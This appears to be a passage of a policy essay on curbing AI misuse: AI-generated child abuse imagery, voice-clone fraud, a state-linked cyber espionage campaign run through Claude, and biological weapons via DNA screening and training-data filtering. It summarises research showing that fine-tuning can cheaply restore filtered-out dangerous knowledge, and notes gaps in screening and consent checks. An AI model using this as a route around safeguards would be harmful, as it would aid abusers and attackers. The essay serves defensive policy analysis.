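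The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material and works to remove it, has published growth figures for 2025 that vary widely by measure. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14% more than in 2024. Reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The Youth Justice Legal Centre's summary, *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), puts the number of videos at 3,443, an increase of 26,385%.

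The last percentage is so large because it starts from only 13 videos. If the charity counted both years in the same way, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders may have switched to video as open-weight models such as Wan became available, or analysts may have spent more time on video. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, writes that 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

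All these figures count only what analysts found, and an offender who generates images offline may never upload any. Hash lists can't detect those images, and they work less well against shared AI material because a model can keep producing new images. Police can act against private collections, since possession is a crime in many countries. Kamachee and colleagues cite dozens of arrests in early 2025 connected to one online community with hundreds of members, but those offenders had formed a group that investigators could trace.

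Part of the trade does resemble the nudification market. In 2025 the IWF found AI-made abuse material on companion-chatbot sites and in advertisements on mainstream social media, where hosts and advertising companies can refuse it. Model-sharing sites could also do more. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often signal that a model is for making sexual fakes of adults or children, and found more than 29,000 models. A suggestive name doesn't prove what a model can do, but the sites could use such a search to decide which models to examine first.

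Testing whether a model can generate child sexual abuse images is legally difficult, because a tester who succeeds has made an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), check models for this ability without breaking the law. Developers could use such tests to find out before release whether their safeguards work, and whether they still work after fine-tuning. No results from the scheme appear to be public yet.

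Model-level safeguards deserve more weight for sexual images of children than for those of adults, because offline generation leaves few later chances to intervene and blocking these images barely affects lawful users. The public would probably accept such safeguards. In a poll for the IWF, 82% of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The safeguards would do the most good in hosted models and in new open-weight video models, since offenders already have copies of the older ones.

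### Voice-clone fraud

A fraudster can use AI to clone someone's voice from a short recording, then phone a relative or an employee and ask for money. Many companies sell voice cloning for lawful purposes, such as narration or helping people who are losing their speech.

Voice-cloning companies could check consent quite easily. A service can ask the speaker to read out a new sentence, then compare that voice with the recording to be cloned. Few did so when Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, examined six services in *AI Voice Cloning* (2025). Its testers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio on four of them, which asked for little more than a ticked box. The other two had made this harder. A nudification site would lose most of its customers if it demanded proof of consent, but a voice service with mainly lawful customers would not, so regulators can reasonably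 require voice services to demand it.

The check would deter relatives playing pranks more than it would deter professional criminals. Open-weight voice models also run on home computers. Someone who expects to make thousands of pounds from a call has a better reason to learn to use one than a teenager curious about a nudification app does.

The criminal still has to get the money, which gives banks a chance to intervene. Payment controls should work better here than against nudification because the person paying is the victim. A nudification customer wants his payment to go through and will look for another way to pay if his card fails. A mother who believes her son needs bail money may be angry when her bank delays the transfer, but the delay gives her time to phone him.

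Britain has given banks a financial reason to intervene. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. The industry body UK Finance reported that losses from this type of fraud still rose by 12% in the first half of 2025, to £257.5 million, while the number of cases fell. These figures cover every kind of deception, including fake investments, and don't separate out fraud that uses cloned voices. They show that making banks pay did not quickly reduce losses overall, but not whether banks are stopping voice-cloning fraud.

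Telephone companies can block calls that display a forged number. This makes a fraudulent call less convincing, though a fraudster can call through a messaging app instead. Banks and phone companies do not need to determine whether AI produced the voice, so their controls would keep working as the imitations improve.

### Cyberattacks

A company that hosts a model can close an attacker's account. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this in September 2025. Anthropic found that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. Over roughly ten days it banned the accounts and warned those affected, but the attackers had already broken into a small number of their targets.

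We can learn little from the bans about what the group did next, and a state-backed team has the money and skill to run a downloaded model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Deep Ignorance* that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind hosted ones. If that is right, a ban delays skilled attackers' access to the best hosted models' capabilities by about that long. The delay is useful if software companies use the better models in that time to find and repair flaws in their software.

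Removing a model's ability to help with cyberattacks would be harder to justify than removing its ability to generate nudity. Much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming, and software owners have to find flaws in order to fix them. A host that refused every such request would hinder defenders, while attackers could turn to an open-weight model. It makes more sense for the host to judge the pattern of use across an account and to give wider access to security teams whose identity it has checked.

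Whether payments offer a choke point depends on the attacker's motive. A criminal who demands a ransom has to collect it, often through a cryptocurrency exchange that can freeze the money, but a spy needs no payment from the victim. In both cases the organisation under attack can do more to protect itself than a woman whose photograph is already online, because it can repair its systems and restrict who has access to them. Account bans can give the organisation time to make these changes, but they aren't a substitute for them.

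### Biological weapons

A language model can give advice and a specialised biological model can help with a design, but neither produces a physical pathogen. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, compared more than 200 points at which someone could intervene, and its report *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) concludes that the most promising is the manufacture of synthetic DNA, which almost every route to an engineered pandemic requires. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and roughly 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

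Unlike card networks, DNA suppliers can see exactly what a customer is buying, because the order contains the DNA sequence. It also includes the buyer's name. To screen an order, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks whether the buyer has a legitimate use for it.

#### How well DNA screening works

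The software does well on known threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers of screening tools a set of test sequences without revealing which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and had an accuracy above 97%.

AI-designed proteins were a harder test for screening tools. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that the tools could not reliably detect harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They worked with the tools' makers on improvements, after which the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. It is unclear whether the remaining 3% are a real threat, because the designs were computer predictions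 and the proteins' actual behavior is unknown. The repair matters as much as the percentage because it shows that screening companies can update their tools when someone finds a weakness, as the operator of a hosted model can.

Good screening software helps only if suppliers use it. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. This doesn't mean the world is close to IFP's target of more than 80% of suppliers screening, because the estimate counts orders rather than companies. If a few big suppliers screen and many small ones don't, most orders are screened even though most companies never screen any. The share of companies that screen is the better guide to the danger, because a malicious buyer can choose a supplier that doesn't.

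Suppliers of synthetic DNA have little commercial reason to screen, since the benefit goes to the public and rivals that skip the checks save money. The cost is falling, and IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI assistance, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer. But voluntary schemes have existed for two decades, and IFP sees no prospect of enough suppliers joining unless the law requires it. An open letter of June 2026 also asked US legislators to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. AI companies give up little by asking another industry to act, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed as well.

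The United States introduced a partial DNA screening requirement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, will have to block any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

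The policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, doesn't cover private laboratories or individuals, though bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, relays other objections. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older benchtop machines are still in use and that some ways of altering DNA don't involve ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

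The policy may still influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that companies elsewhere may adopt American standards to keep access to the US market. IFP found at least one case in which a German supplier began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

#### Filtering what a model learns

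O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a language model. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

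To avoid creating a hazard, the researchers measured knowledge of related but harmless biology. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one of the two main tests, and as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) from relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

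The protection is much less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50, but only if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the text they used came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Someone who wants to restore nudity to an image model doesn't face this obstacle.

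Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment shows that filtering training data can be undone cheaply when the missing data is easy to get. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn patterns in protein sequences. The filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected the rest, though most of the loss in predicting the effects of mutations came from a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences, which came from a public database, then restored the performance. This cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

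Developers may be able to make retraining harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with repeated training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which they used as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, had to be retrained on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training. On medical exam questions, the method also lost its lead over a more precise form of filtering by the end of the longest test.

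Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when the relevant passage was included. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies such as producing toxic language.

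Filtering is a useful addition to DNA screening. It could deprive people with little expertise of an easy source of advice, especially if they can't find the data needed to restore it. It offers much less protection against a trained biologist with access to the literature, but the biologist would still need to obtain the DNA.

### The five misuses side by side

| Misuse | Typical users | Is there a retail market? | Who can refuse outside the model? | Is a partial reduction enough? | Verdict |
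|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification of adults | Mostly casual, with some skilled suppliers | Yes | App stores, search engines, hosts, payment companies, platforms | Worthwhile, since each fake prevented spares someone | Choke points, with safeguards in hosted models |
| Child sexual abuse material | Mixed, including committed offenders working offline | In part | Hosts and platforms; only police for private collections | Worthwhile, but no remaining level is acceptable | Model-level safeguards first, with choke points for sites and advertisements |
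| Voice-clone fraud | Criminals seeking profit | Yes, mostly for lawful use | Banks and telephone companies | Worthwhile | Payment controls first, with consent checks |
| Cyberattacks | Often skilled | In part | The target; exchanges that handle ransoms | Usually, but not for critical systems | Account bans to buy time, with stronger defences at the target |
| Biological weapons | Very few, but determined | No, though DNA is on sale | DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines | Only while attempts are rare | DNA screening first, with filtering as a second barrier |

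Choke points act at different stages of misuse, which the table cannot fully show. DNA suppliers and banks act before the main harm occurs, whereas a social network that removes a fake nude acts afterwards. A choke point is therefore most valuable when it controls something the misuser still needs.

### Rare disasters leave little to learn from

Women report nudified pictures of themselves, and researchers can track the sites' traffic and prices and look for users elsewhere after a site closes. This evidence is poor, but it accumulates. A government that chooses the wrong control can see that the abuse continues and try another. By contrast, IFP knows of no case in which someone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nobody can measure how often screening deters attackers or sends them to another supplier.

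The value of a partial control also works differently when one success is a disaster. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, and screening cuts this to 2%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each. These invented figures give the following results:

| Attempts | Chance of disaster without screening | With screening |
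|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 87% |

DNA screening removes four-fifths of the successes in every row. A reduction that large would be excellent against nudification, but against a disaster it helps greatly only if few people try, and very little if many do. This is the best argument for adding safeguards to models even when a specialist could undo them. If AI lets many more people make a serious attempt, a safeguard that keeps out the least skilled reduces the number of attempts (n), while DNA screening reduces each attempt's chance of success (p).

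IFP relies on a simulation rather than records of real attacks. The simulated attacker may give up, look for a supplier that doesn't screen, or get caught. The results suggest that screening by a small share of companies achieves almost nothing and that the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. These thresholds depend on assumptions about how attackers think, which nobody has been able to check.

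IFP supports its case with the example of LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thefts fell sharply in US cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried one. But this example fits poorly with a simulation in which low coverage is nearly useless. Car thieves steal repeatedly, so they are likely to take a car with a tracker eventually, while someone planning a biological attack may need to place only a few orders. The comparison supports IFP's advice to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen, but not its target of 80%.

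That advice also conflicts with the new American policy. IFP warns against publishing a list of suppliers that screen, because it would reveal which ones don't. But scientists can't buy only from certified suppliers unless they know which companies those are. A law covering every supplier would solve most of this problem within the United States, though not for orders from countries without such a law.

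Test orders provide more direct evidence than simulations. IFP says its staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office without facing any questions. Several larger tests have found similar gaps, although experts dispute the methods of one from 2025. NIST will now test screening tools and suppliers itself. If it repeated the same tests every year and published only the overall failure rate, without naming companies, governments could see whether screening was improving, and attackers would not learn which suppliers had failed.
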